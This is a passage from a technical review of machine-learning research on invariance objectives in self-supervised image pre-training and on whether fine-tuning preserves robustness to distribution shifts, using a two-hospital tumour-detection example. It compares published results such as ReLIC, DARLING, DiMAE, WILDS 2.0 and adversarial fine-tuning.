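Augmentation also gives the encoder more varied images to learn from, which could help even if the encoder did not become invariant. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of variety from that of invariance using DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. In the original recipe, each crop of an image gets its own random colour changes, blurring and flips, so the encoder has to ignore these edits to produce matching representations of the crops. In the "shared" version, all crops of an image get the same edits, so the encoder still trains on edited images but the loss no longer rewards ignoring the edits.

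This comparison nearly isolates the effect of an invariance objective. Moutakanni and colleagues pre-trained a large encoder each way on ImageNet-22k, a bigger version of ImageNet, and trained linear probes on two sets of satellite images and four of chest X-rays. The shared version scored 0.5 to 2.3 points higher on five of the six sets and 0.2 points lower on the other. It also did better on two collections of product photographs but worse on logos and road signs. The original version did better on ordinary ImageNet classification, though both scored well above 80%. They conclude that the extra variety matters more than the invariance, and that enforcing invariance becomes less useful with more data.

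However, the two encoders differed little in invariance. The average cosine similarity between edited versions of one image was 0.69 for the original and 0.64 for the shared version, and both recipes still rewarded agreement between different crops. Similarly, when Xiao and colleagues rotated both views of an image by the same angle, their encoder's accuracy at detecting rotation recovered only from 43.3% to 45.5%. Encoders can therefore remain invariant even when training no longer rewards the invariance, so these comparisons may understate its effect.

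Recent studies of body signals are more favourable to invariance. *OSF* (2026) studied models of sleep recordings, which combine several sensor channels. Existing models did badly when some channels were missing. It kept the contrastive method fixed and compared hiding only stretches of time with hiding whole channels as well. Hiding channels improved downstream results by a large margin, and a similar experiment with DINO also favoured it. Software can imitate a missing channel exactly, but not a new laboratory's stain.

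*Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) compares pre-training objectives for brain recordings while holding the architecture, pre-training data and adaptation fixed. Predicting masked parts of the signal gave useful features but did not consistently transfer best. Objectives that went beyond masked prediction showed larger gains on harder transfers, such as to a different arrangement of electrodes.

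### What happens when the encoder is no longer frozen

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Speicher and colleagues took the same pairs of models, with the linear layer already trained, and updated all the weights for another 50 epochs. They used 200 or 2,000 target images, about 7 or 67 for each of the 30 objects. On CIFAR, they used 1% or 10% of the original training data.

With 200 target images, the models pre-trained with the right transformations remained significantly more accurate than their partners. With 2,000, their advantage shrank, but they still did at least as well in every comparison. The CIFAR experiments followed the same pattern. Speicher and colleagues argue that the mismatched models learned the missing invariances from the target images, and that with enough of those images, fine-tuning approaches training from scratch. If so, the gap shrank because the weaker models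 caught up, and the stronger ones may have kept their invariance, although comparing accuracies cannot show whether they did.

Speicher and colleagues' fine-tuning images contained every transformation in the test images, so a model could learn to ignore those transformations. In the hospital case, however, hospital A's labelled patches contain only hospital A's stain, so they cannot teach an encoder invariance to hospital B's stain or help preserve that invariance if the encoder already has it. More fine-tuning data from hospital A could therefore leave the invariant encoder's advantage intact or destroy it.

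The edits in Transforms-2D are also simpler than a change of stain, which alters the whole slide rather than one pasted object. But the dataset could still help answer the question about fine-tuning. An experimenter could pre-train one encoder to ignore rotation and another not to, fine-tune both on upright objects only, and test them on rotated ones, measuring each encoder's sensitivity to rotation before and after fine-tuning.

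## Benchmark trials of invariance objectives during pre-training

In a benchmark trial, researchers pre-train an encoder with an invariance objective, adapt it with labeled data from familiar domains and measure its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. These trials are closer to hospital B's situation than tests on synthetic images are, but their gains are harder to attribute to the objective because most trials also change the augmentations, the architecture or the starting weights.

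### ReLIC on corrupted and redrawn images

Mitrovic and colleagues pre-trained an image encoder on unlabelled ImageNet photographs with ReLIC, an objective that penalises predictions that change when an image is augmented. They froze the encoder, trained a linear probe on labelled ImageNet photographs and tested it on two shifted datasets. ImageNet-C contains photographs altered by 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

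Mitrovic and colleagues compared ReLIC with SimCLR and BYOL. SimCLR is a contrastive method that uses the same augmentations but no separate invariance penalty. BYOL uses no negatives. It trains the encoder to predict, from one view of an image, a target network's output for another view. The target network plays the same role as the teacher in DINOv3. Mitrovic and colleagues built ReLIC with and without a target network, to match BYOL and SimCLR respectively. Every encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 24 million parameters.

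Without a target network, ReLIC scored 70.3% on ordinary photographs and SimCLR 69.3%. The gap was wider under shift, at 22.6% against 18.3% on ImageNet-R and about 40% against 31% on ImageNet-C. Mitrovic and colleagues also calculated a relative error for each corruption $c$,

$$\mathrm{rCE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_s \left(E^{A}_{s,c} - E^{A}_{\text{clean}}\right)},$$

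where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at strength $s$ and $A$ marks AlexNet, an older image classifier. This measure counts only the errors that the corruption adds, so it serves a purpose similar to effective robustness. Its average was 87.7% for ReLIC and 111.9% for SimCLR. ReLIC therefore lost roughly a fifth less accuracy to corruption, which its one-point advantage on clean photographs cannot explain.

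With a target network, the differences were much smaller. ReLIC beat BYOL by 0.5 points on ordinary photographs, 0.8 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-C, and its relative error was 88.4% against BYOL's 90.0%. But BYOL also rewards invariance, so this comparison is between two invariance objectives. BYOL's loss is the squared distance between the representations of two views, which Mitrovic and colleagues note is similar to one form of their own penalty.

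The comparison with SimCLR comes closer to adding a penalty to a method that lacks one, but the methods also differ in other ways, including ReLIC's four-layer projector, whose depth and width the researchers had tuned. Neither comparison sets the penalty's weight $\alpha$ to zero while leaving the rest of ReLIC unchanged, and the results include no measure of spread. The adaptive-temperature method of Lewis and colleagues allows a control without the penalty, because setting $\tau_\beta$ to zero reduces its loss to ordinary InfoNCE.

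### More views and removed backgrounds

Tomasev and colleagues extended ReLIC to ReLICv2, which compares four large and two small views of each image and sometimes removes the background before making a large view. They again trained linear probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on five shifted collections. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs chosen to resemble the originals, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The ReLIC row gives results for the version with a target network.

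| Encoder | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 53.2% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 3.9% | 14.6% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 62.2% | 42.8% | 23.0% | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| ReLIC | 74.8% | 63.1% | 44.5% | 23.8% | 9.1% | 23.8% |
| ReLICv2 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 44.8% | 23.9% | 9.9% | 25.9% |
| Supervised | 76.5% | 65.1% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 6.1% | 26.6% |

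ReLICv2 improved on ReLIC by 2.3 points on ordinary photographs and by about as much on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, even though background removal might be expected to help most on ObjectNet, where the backgrounds are unusual. There was almost no gain on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Accuracy on individual ImageNet-C corruptions changed more, in both directions. It rose from 30.5% to 34.5% under zoom blur and fell from 36.6% to 31.1% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

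The supervised row needs caution because two papers report different results for supervised training on ImageNet-R. Tomasev and colleagues describe ReLICv2 as on par with supervised training on the out-of-distribution sets, and the two are level on ImageNet-R in their table. But Mitrovic and colleagues had reported 36.1% for a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, 12 points above the supervised figure in that table, although the two papers give the same figures for SimCLR, BYOL and ReLIC. The higher figure might come from a classifier that chose among only the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, which leads to fewer mistakes than choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Measured against that figure, both versions of ReLIC are far behind supervised training on ImageNet-R.

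One experiment helps separate the effect of the invariance penalty from that of the extra views. Tomasev and colleagues gave SimCLR the same six views and background removal as ReLICv2 and trained each method for 100 epochs. The results are for ordinary photographs.

| Views in pre-training | SimCLR | ReLIC family |
|---|---|---|
| Two views | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Six views, some without background | 66.2% | 67.5% |

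The method with the penalty was 3.4 points worse with two views but 1.3 points better with six. The penalty may therefore be useful only when the views are varied enough, or it may just need longer training to help with two views, since ReLIC overtook SimCLR in the 1,000-epoch runs. The methods also differ in their target network and number of negatives. Tomasev and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on shifted images, where it would have been most informative.

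Tomasev and colleagues tested whether more varied pre-training data would help by pre-training ReLICv2 on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, for the equivalent of 5,000 passes through ImageNet. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 11.3 points lower on ImageNet-C than after pre-training on ImageNet. They suggest that JFT-300M differs more from these test sets than ImageNet does, since the test sets are all based on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 6.7%, 8.7% and 5.4% after 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 passes, with no clear trend. Swings this large make the 0.8-point difference between ReLIC and ReLICv2 on the same test hard to interpret.

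### More labels, full fine-tuning and larger encoders

ReLICv2's lead over BYOL depended on how researchers adapted the encoder. It was 2.8 points with a linear probe trained on all of ImageNet's labels. With full fine-tuning, it was 4.9 points using 1% of the labels and 3.6 points using 10%.

Tomasev and colleagues also transferred both encoders to 11 other image datasets, including ones of food, cars, aircraft and flowers. ReLICv2 led by an average of 2.9 points with linear probes but only 0.3 points after full fine-tuning. On cars, for example, it scored 75.1% against 67.8% with the encoder frozen and 92.3% against 91.6% after full fine-tuning. These are all in-distribution accuracies, so the two encoders could still differ under shift.

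Larger networks narrowed the lead too. With a ResNet-50 four times as wide (375 million parameters), ReLICv2 led BYOL by 0.8 points on a linear probe but fell 1.1 points behind when the researchers fully fine-tuned the network on 10% of the labels. They suspect it needed more fine-tuning, since they gave it 20 epochs and BYOL's developers used 30 or 50.

Even this network is small compared with DINOv3, and the comparisons by network size cover only ordinary photographs. Ruan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about modern encoders, having got small gains from an invariance term on top of CLIP. Their results suggest that the term can still help when the starting encoder is already strong, at least while it stays frozen.

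### DARLING and pre-training on several styles

ReLIC edits photographs to prepare an encoder for new styles, whereas DARLING pre-trains on images in several styles and mostly compares each one with negatives from its own style. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a randomly initialised ResNet-18 without class labels on paintings, photographs and sketches from DomainNet. They then trained it on labelled images in the same three styles and tested it on clip art, infographics and quick drawings, which neither stage had included. For PACS, they held out each of the four styles in turn. Chance accuracy was 5% on DomainNet (20 classes) and about 14% on PACS (seven classes).

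The table averages accuracy over the unseen styles. DARLING builds on MoCo V2, a contrastive method. It also uses a step from AdCo, another contrastive method, that adjusts the stored negatives to make them harder to reject.

| Test collection | Labels used | No pre-training | MoCo V2 | AdCo | SimCLR V2 | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 1% | 4.8% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
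| DomainNet | 5% | 7.5% | 17.2% | 19.1% | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| DomainNet | 10% | 10.5% | 19.7% | 20.6% | 23.1% | 23.9% |
| DomainNet | 100% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 38.6% | 42.3% | 46.2% |
| PACS | 1% | 13.8% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| PACS | 5% | 16.1% | 30.6% | 31.2% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| PACS | 10% | 15.8% | 32.1% | 32.8% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| PACS | 100% | 30.3% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 50.1% | 51.2% |

DARLING beat MoCo V2 by 2 to 10 points in every row. It led SimCLR V2 by at most 4 points and trailed it in two rows, although Zhang and colleagues write that DARLING had the best average at every label fraction. Each figure is the mean of three runs, reported without a measure of spread, so differences of about one point on PACS could easily be due to chance.

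With all the labels, AdCo, which uses harder negatives, did slightly worse than MoCo V2 on both collections. Harder negatives alone therefore didn't help, which suggests that most of DARLING's improvement came from sorting the negatives by domain. This doesn't prove that invariance was responsible. A sketch is harder to tell apart from another sketch than from a photograph, so negatives from the same style may also teach the encoder finer distinctions between objects.

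On DomainNet, the lead over MoCo V2 grew from 2.0 points with 1% of the labels to 7.2 with all of them. This makes sense because the extra labels covered only paintings, photographs and sketches, so the network could not learn about clip art from them.

However, Zhang and colleagues trained only a linear classifier with 1% or 5% of the labels, and updated the whole network with 10% or more. On PACS with sketches held out, going from 5% to 10% of the labels lowered DARLING's accuracy from 36.5% to 30.2% and SimCLR V2's from 36.8% to 28.3%. Neither method lost appreciable accuracy on the other three styles. The drop may be an early sign that full fine-tuning destroys robustness, but the network without pre-training also got worse on sketches.

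DARLING still led when Zhang and colleagues used different classes for pre-training and adaptation. With 40 other DomainNet classes for pre-training, DARLING beat MoCo V2 by 3.9 points, and with 100 it won by 6.9. In another trial, they pre-trained on CIFAR-100 images with four types of corruption, adapted to CIFAR-10 images with four different types and tested on four more. DARLING scored 78.9%, SimCLR V2 76.2% and MoCo V2 75.1%. When they changed which corruptions they used at each stage, DARLING's lead over SimCLR V2 fell from 2.7 points to 0.2.

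They also replaced ordinary fine-tuning with two methods designed for unseen domains. Pre-training with DARLING instead of MoCo V2 still raised average accuracy on DomainNet, by 1.7 to 10.2 points depending on the fine-tuning method and the choice of styles.

Zhang and colleagues also compared DARLING with starting from ordinary ImageNet weights. When they pre-trained on 100 or more DomainNet classes, DARLING gave higher accuracy with less than a tenth as many pre-training images. However, those images came from the same styles as the labelled data, and the network, ResNet-18, is small, so the result doesn't show that DARLING would improve a large encoder that has already seen many styles.

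The baselines may also have been poorly tuned. BYOL clearly beat SimCLR in the ImageNet trials, but in this one it scored 4.7% on DomainNet with 1% of the labels, no better than guessing. It may have needed different training settings, and the other baselines might also have done better with more tuning.

### Masked autoencoders on the same tests

Yang and colleagues reported much larger gains on the same unseen styles and label fractions with DiMAE, which disguises an image's style and gives each domain its own decoder. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary masked autoencoder (MAE), which leaves the style unchanged and has one decoder.

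| Labels used | DomainNet: MAE | DomainNet: DiMAE | PACS: MAE | PACS: DiMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.2% | 19.2% | 24.9% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 20.4% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 40.9% |
| 10% | 33.5% | 45.4% | 31.8% | 58.7% |
| 100% | 37.0% | 56.1% | 32.2% | 64.4% |

As in DARLING's trial, the researchers trained only a linear classifier at the two lower label fractions and the whole network at the two higher ones. DiMAE's advantage was larger with full fine-tuning. On DomainNet, it rose from 5 points with 5% of the labels to 12 with 10%, and reached 19 with all of them. If the gain comes from invariance, full fine-tuning could have removed it but did not.

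There are reasons to doubt the size of the gain. On PACS, ten times as many labels raised the ordinary MAE's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 32.2%, barely above the 30.3% of a ResNet-18 with no pre-training, so the MAE may have been badly tuned for this task. Yang and colleagues also say they started from ImageNet pre-training, but it is unclear whether the ordinary MAE did too.

The comparison between DiMAE and DARLING is even less fair. DiMAE used a vision transformer, while the contrastive results were taken from the earlier ResNet-18 trial, where every network started from random weights. DiMAE's 9.9-point lead over DARLING on DomainNet with all labels therefore reflects a new objective, a new architecture and, apparently, better initial weights.

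Yang and colleagues also ran a test without a distribution shift. They pre-trained on all four PACS styles, then trained and tested a separate linear probe within each style. DiMAE averaged 72.0% and the ordinary MAE 71.2%, but the ordinary MAE was 4 points better on sketches. DiMAE thus helped little when the labeled and test images shared a style, as one would expect if it mainly made the representation less dependent on style.

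Yang and colleagues also varied the parts of DiMAE separately, using a smaller network and linear probes tested on clip art. The full method scored 48.6%, compared with 36.9% without the disguise and 38.1% with the disguise but only one decoder. The disguise and the separate decoders therefore seem to help only when used together. Extra decoder capacity doesn't explain the gain, because separate decoders with one layer each reached 44.9%, while a single decoder with 12 layers reached 38.0%.

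These figures probably contain an error. To test the disguise, the researchers replaced it with two methods that also mix the images' contents, and reported 38.09% and 37.50%. They reported the same two values for the single decoder with their two versions of the disguise. Four different training runs are unlikely to match in pairs to two decimal places. The 38.09% for a single decoder also appears in the separate tests of decoder depth, so the ten-point drop from mixing contents is the more doubtful result.

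### Real shifts in WILDS 2.0

WILDS 2.0, an extension of WILDS by Sagawa and colleagues, tests methods on shifts that arise in practice. Some of these, such as the differences between two hospitals' slides, are less obvious than the differences between photographs and paintings or sketches. The extension adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets, which include tissue slides, satellite images, wildlife photographs and product reviews.

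Only some of the methods in the benchmark involve invariance in pre-training. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) and CORAL instead align the domains while the network learns the labels. Their penalty applies until training ends, so no later stage can undo the invariance. If DANN fails at hospital B, that is evidence against alignment, but it doesn't show how an encoder would have performed if it had learned invariance before seeing any tumour labels.

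SwAV and masked language modelling are true pre-training methods. SwAV trains an encoder to assign two augmented views of an image to the same cluster, which rewards invariance to the augmentations. Masked language modelling trains a model to predict hidden words in a text. WILDS 2.0 takes a language model already trained on general text and uses this method to continue its training on unlabelled examples from the task.

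The unlabelled data produced clear gains on only two of the eight datasets, the lymph-node slides of Camelyon17 and the satellite images of FMoW. Continued language-model pre-training did not help, which shows that more unlabelled text from the task is not enough by itself. This provides little evidence about invariance objectives, because predicting hidden words doesn't reward a model for representing two reviewers' texts alike.

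The results for images are more relevant to the question. Random colour changes imitate some of the differences in staining between laboratories, so training on SwAV's augmented views might help a model transfer from one hospital to another. However, no standard augmentation imitates the change from one wildlife camera's forest to another.

WILDS 2.0 compares alignment and self-supervised pre-training as alternatives, as Shen and colleagues did on DomainNet. To find out whether alignment adds anything to contrastive learning, researchers would have to train a contrastive encoder with and without a domain-adversarial term. The two approaches nearly tied on DomainNet, which gives some reason to expect little benefit from adding the term.

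### Three confounds

A pre-training method can help because the model has already seen the test domain. WILDS 2.0 allows this by design, so it can test how well a method prepares a model for a hospital known in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested the harder case by keeping the test styles out of pre-training.

Yang and colleagues also held out the test domain in their own pre-training, but their network started from ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs. It had therefore already trained on photographs even when they held out the ones in PACS. With 1% of the labels, DiMAE beat DARLING by 21 points on photographs, 12 on art and 3 on sketches, and lost by 2 on cartoons. One would expect this pattern if much of DiMAE's lead came from the ImageNet start.

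Another risk is tuning on shifted data. Mitrovic and colleagues tried up to 72 combinations of settings for the linear probe and chose the best on four extra corruption types, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which resemble the noise and blur in the final test. They kept the exact test corruptions out of the search but still used information about the kind of shift to expect. Hospital A's developers would have no such information about hospital B. The tuning also favours ReLIC if SimCLR and BYOL did not get an equally thorough search. Yang and colleagues compared decoder depths on clip art, one of the three test styles in their main trial, so their choice of eight layers may suit that style in particular.

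Unequal augmentation may be the most serious confound because its effects are large. SwAV scored 70.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs with SimCLR's augmentations and 75.3% with its own stronger ones, according to figures that Mitrovic and colleagues collected. The objective was the same in both cases, yet the difference of 5.2 points is five times ReLIC's lead over SimCLR on the same test. Mitrovic and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same augmentations as SimCLR. In most of the ReLICv2 results, ReLICv2 had extra views and background removal that the methods it was compared with lacked. A fair trial also has to match the augmentations used during adaptation, because these made a large difference to ordinary training on Camelyon17.

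## What fine-tuning does to robustness gained in pre-training

Hospital A's developers will often fine-tune the whole encoder, because this usually gives the highest accuracy on their own slides. Training then optimizes only for accuracy on hospital A's patches, with no term for keeping the encoder invariant to other stains. Most research on this step examines how fine-tuning affects useful features in general, without comparing encoders pre-trained with and without an invariance objective. Only a few experiments test an invariance directly.

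### How updating the encoder distorts its features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a network simple enough for exact mathematics. Its encoder multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $B$ to get the features. Its head, the final layer that turns features into a prediction, applies the weights $v$. When the correct output is $y$, gradient descent on the squared error changes the encoder by an amount proportional to

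$$(y - v^\top Bx)\, v\, x^\top.$$

If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$ ($x^\top u = 0$), fine-tuning does not change its features $Bu$. But fine-tuning does change both the head, which is used for all inputs, and the features of the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion".

A two-dimensional example shows how fine-tuning can destroy an invariance. Suppose a piece of tumour tissue gives the input (1, 0) under hospital A's stain and (0, 1) under hospital B's, and the correct output for both is 20. Pre-training has produced an encoder with one feature, $g(x) = 3x_1 + 3x_2$, which is invariant to the stain because it equals 3 for both inputs. A linear probe trained only on hospital A sets the head's weight to 20/3 and outputs 20 for both inputs.

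Full fine-tuning usually starts with a random head, but for simplicity we set its weight to zero. Training on hospital A then raises the head's weight and the encoder's first weight together. If the steps are very small, the square of the encoder's first weight minus the square of the head's weight stays at $3^2 - 0^2 = 9$. Training stops when the product of these two weights reaches 20, with the encoder's first weight at 5 and the head's weight at 4. The encoder's second weight is still 3, because hospital A's patches never involve it.

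| Adaptation | Encoder weights | Head weight | Output at hospital A | Output at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3 and 3 | 6.67 | 20 | 20 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 and 3 | 4 | 20 | 12 |

The two stains now get different features, 5 and 3, although the invariant encoder could have fitted hospital A's data just as well. Stopping early would not help. The head's weight climbs steadily from 0 to 4, so the output for hospital B climbs from 0 to 12 and is never closer to 20 than at the end. (If the detector reports tumour whenever the output exceeds 10, it still gets this patch right. Distortion of this size changes the decision only for patches nearer the cut-off.)

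Kumar and colleagues prove a version for any number of features. If the pre-trained features are good and the head starts far from the ideal one, the error on inputs outside the training directions stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning. The head would have to approach the ideal head for the original features to do well on those inputs, because their features have not moved. But it can't move that far without changing the features of the training inputs, and then the ideal head no longer fits them. The theorem covers linear networks with a squared-error loss and requires test inputs that extend into directions the training data don't cover. Real stains are not at right angles, so fine-tuning on hospital A's data would also change hospital B's features to some extent.

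### Training the head first

One remedy that follows from this argument is to train a linear probe first, then use it as the starting head for full fine-tuning. In the example, the probe already fits hospital A perfectly, so the factor $y - v^\top Bx$ is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this works assumes perfect pre-trained features, but they also tested it on ten real shifts, using encoders pre-trained by contrastive learning or, like CLIP, on captioned images. The table gives accuracies for five of the shifts and averages for all ten.

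| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Head first, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, from sketches to other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Living-17, new subtypes of animal | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Satellite images, from North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another set of small photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close replication | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
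| Average OOD accuracy (ten tests) | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average ID accuracy (six datasets) | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

The linear probe's average lead over full fine-tuning comes mostly from three tests: DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A (photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers). They account for about 60 of the 69 points by which it leads in total. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning was also five points worse in-distribution, possibly because there were only about 20,000 training images. Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely replicate the training data. It also did better on Living-17, by 71% to 66% out of distribution, when the researchers started from a weaker encoder, whose faults remain if it is frozen.

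Measurements of the features only partly support the theory. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. Training the head first cut both distances to about a twentieth. But under full fine-tuning, OOD features moved almost 90% as far as ID features, whereas in the linear theory they do not move at all in the uncovered directions. These distances also do not measure invariance, because the features of two scans of the same piece of tissue could both move a long way and still be identical.

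A further test fits the explanation better. If training the head first helps by protecting the initial features, it should help only when pre-training has made those features useful. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) classifies astronomical objects from their changing brightness, training on nearby objects and testing mostly on distant ones. Training the head first raised the OOD accuracy of a pre-trained network from 78.6% to 79.5%. For a network with random initial weights, it lowered OOD accuracy from 68.4% to 67.1% and ID accuracy from 77.9% to 65.7%.

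### Effective robustness rises and then disappears

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. Most of their encoders were pre-trained as classifiers on large labelled datasets, including JFT, with no separate invariance objective. During fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the encoders' effective robustness rose to a peak partway through and then declined. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Networks trained from random weights had no comparable peak.

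As effective robustness declined, OOD accuracy kept rising along with ID accuracy, but more slowly than expected from the trend across other models. A developer who stopped fine-tuning at peak effective robustness would therefore get a model with lower accuracy on both test sets than the finished one. The fine-tuned network that had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2 kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, where the shifts are larger.

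At its peak, the best network correctly classified 237 images that every model in a large comparison set had misclassified, about a tenth of all such images. Pre-training had therefore given it abilities that ordinary ImageNet training doesn't produce. Larger networks and larger, more varied pre-training datasets gave higher peaks. But an encoder pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k had a peak about one point lower when it was fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet and then CIFAR-10 than when it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 alone.

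Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images into CIFAR-10 fine-tuning to test whether a network that kept its ability on the pre-training task would also stay robust. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 63%, rather than to 39% as it did without those images. Effective robustness did not improve, so keeping the old ability was evidently not enough to keep robustness on the new task.

Feature distortion can't be the whole explanation either. A CLIP model that classifies images by comparing them with class names, without training on ImageNet labels, had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A linear probe on CLIP's frozen features had none. Both used the same encoder, so the loss must have come from the head, which can learn to use features that predict labels well only in the adaptation data. So an encoder could stay just as invariant while the model built on it lost its effective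 robustness.

Effective robustness also explains the reversal on CIFAR-10.1 in the earlier table. The trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for this test is

$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.832 \times \text{log-odds}_{\text{ID}} - 0.474.$$

The linear probe of Kumar and colleagues had an ID accuracy of 91.8% and scored 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with the 82.3% that the trend predicts. Full fine-tuning had an ID accuracy of 97.3% and scored 92.3%, compared with a predicted 92.5%. Both scores are within half a point of the trend, so fine-tuning's ten-point advantage on CIFAR-10.1 is about what we would expect from its higher ID accuracy.

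### Large pre-training sets can lose their advantage

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, tested whether a better starting point leads to a more robust result. They took a group of shifted ImageNet collections, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs, fine-tuned an encoder on one of them and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with each collection in turn. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is accuracy on collection $j$ before fine-tuning and $A_i^{(j)}$ is accuracy after fine-tuning on collection $i$, the score for collection $i$ is

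$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right).$$

A negative score means that fine-tuning on one kind of shift made the model worse, on average, at the others.

Before this fine-tuning, the encoder pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, scored 68.8% on ImageNet-R and 55.4% on sketches, compared with 38.0% and 28.0% for an encoder pre-trained only on ImageNet. Fine-tuning generally made all the encoders less robust. Hwang and colleagues report that it could leave the LAION-2B encoder less robust than encoders with smaller pre-training sets, especially when the downstream dataset was small. Linear probing was the best way to adapt the LAION-2B encoder.

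This result is a reason for caution about fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that varied pre-training data cause fragility. The encoders differed in their pre-training objectives as well as their data. All had also had ordinary ImageNet training so that they could share a classifier, and experiments by Andreassen and colleagues suggest that such training can itself remove some robustness. In the main experiments, every encoder was trained for ten epochs at the same learning rate, which may have been too high for some of them. The score also measures change, so an encoder that starts with high accuracy can lose more.

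Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between ImageNet and each downstream collection. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet tended to drop more when this distance was larger, but the distance did not consistently predict accuracy on the shifted collections. Hospital A's developers therefore couldn't reliably predict how well the encoder will do at hospital B by testing what it has forgotten.

### Adversarial robustness as an explicit invariance

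Adversarial robustness offers a more direct test, because researchers train for it explicitly and can measure it before and after adaptation. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier fail. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst permitted perturbation,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

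where $f$ is the classifier, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is its largest permitted size. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, each colour value in a pixel can change by up to 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The loss rewards correct predictions for every version of the image within this range, so it asks for invariance of the prediction and only indirectly for invariance of the representation.

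In 2020, Salman and colleagues reported in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that networks pre-trained for adversarial robustness were often more accurate on new tasks than ordinary ones, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet. This gain in ordinary accuracy need not carry over to shifted data. In 2022, Yamada and Otani reported in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* that networks trained to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur did not retain that robustness after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. This resembles the case of the tumour detector, since developers had trained for a specific kind of robustness and fine-tuning removed it.

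Developers can also start with an ordinary encoder and train for adversarial robustness during adaptation. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tried this with six encoders on five tasks that included naming aircraft, cars and dog breeds. Earlier researchers had argued that the encoder must already be robust, and the first results seemed to support this. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, accuracy on unperturbed images in their initial comparison of two encoders was at least 10% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and on some tasks the network hardly learned at all.

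Validation accuracy rose from the first epoch with ordinary fine-tuning, but with perturbations of 4/255 it began to rise only around epoch 10 on a collection of varied objects, epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Final accuracy tended to be worse when the delay was longer. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore started with no perturbation and gradually increased it to the target size. The table compares this schedule with a fixed perturbation; Swin is a type of vision transformer.

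| Encoder and task | Fixed: clean images | Fixed: perturbed images | Schedule: clean images | Schedule: perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Swin, varied objects | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
| Swin, dog breeds | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |
| CLIP encoder, cars | 2.8% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 74.1% |

On aircraft and cars, the schedule produced a usable classifier where fine-tuning without it had failed. On dog breeds, it raised accuracy on clean images by 11 points but lowered accuracy on perturbed ones by 2.6 points. Ngnawé and colleagues weigh the two by averaging accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target. The schedule had the higher average in all four rows.

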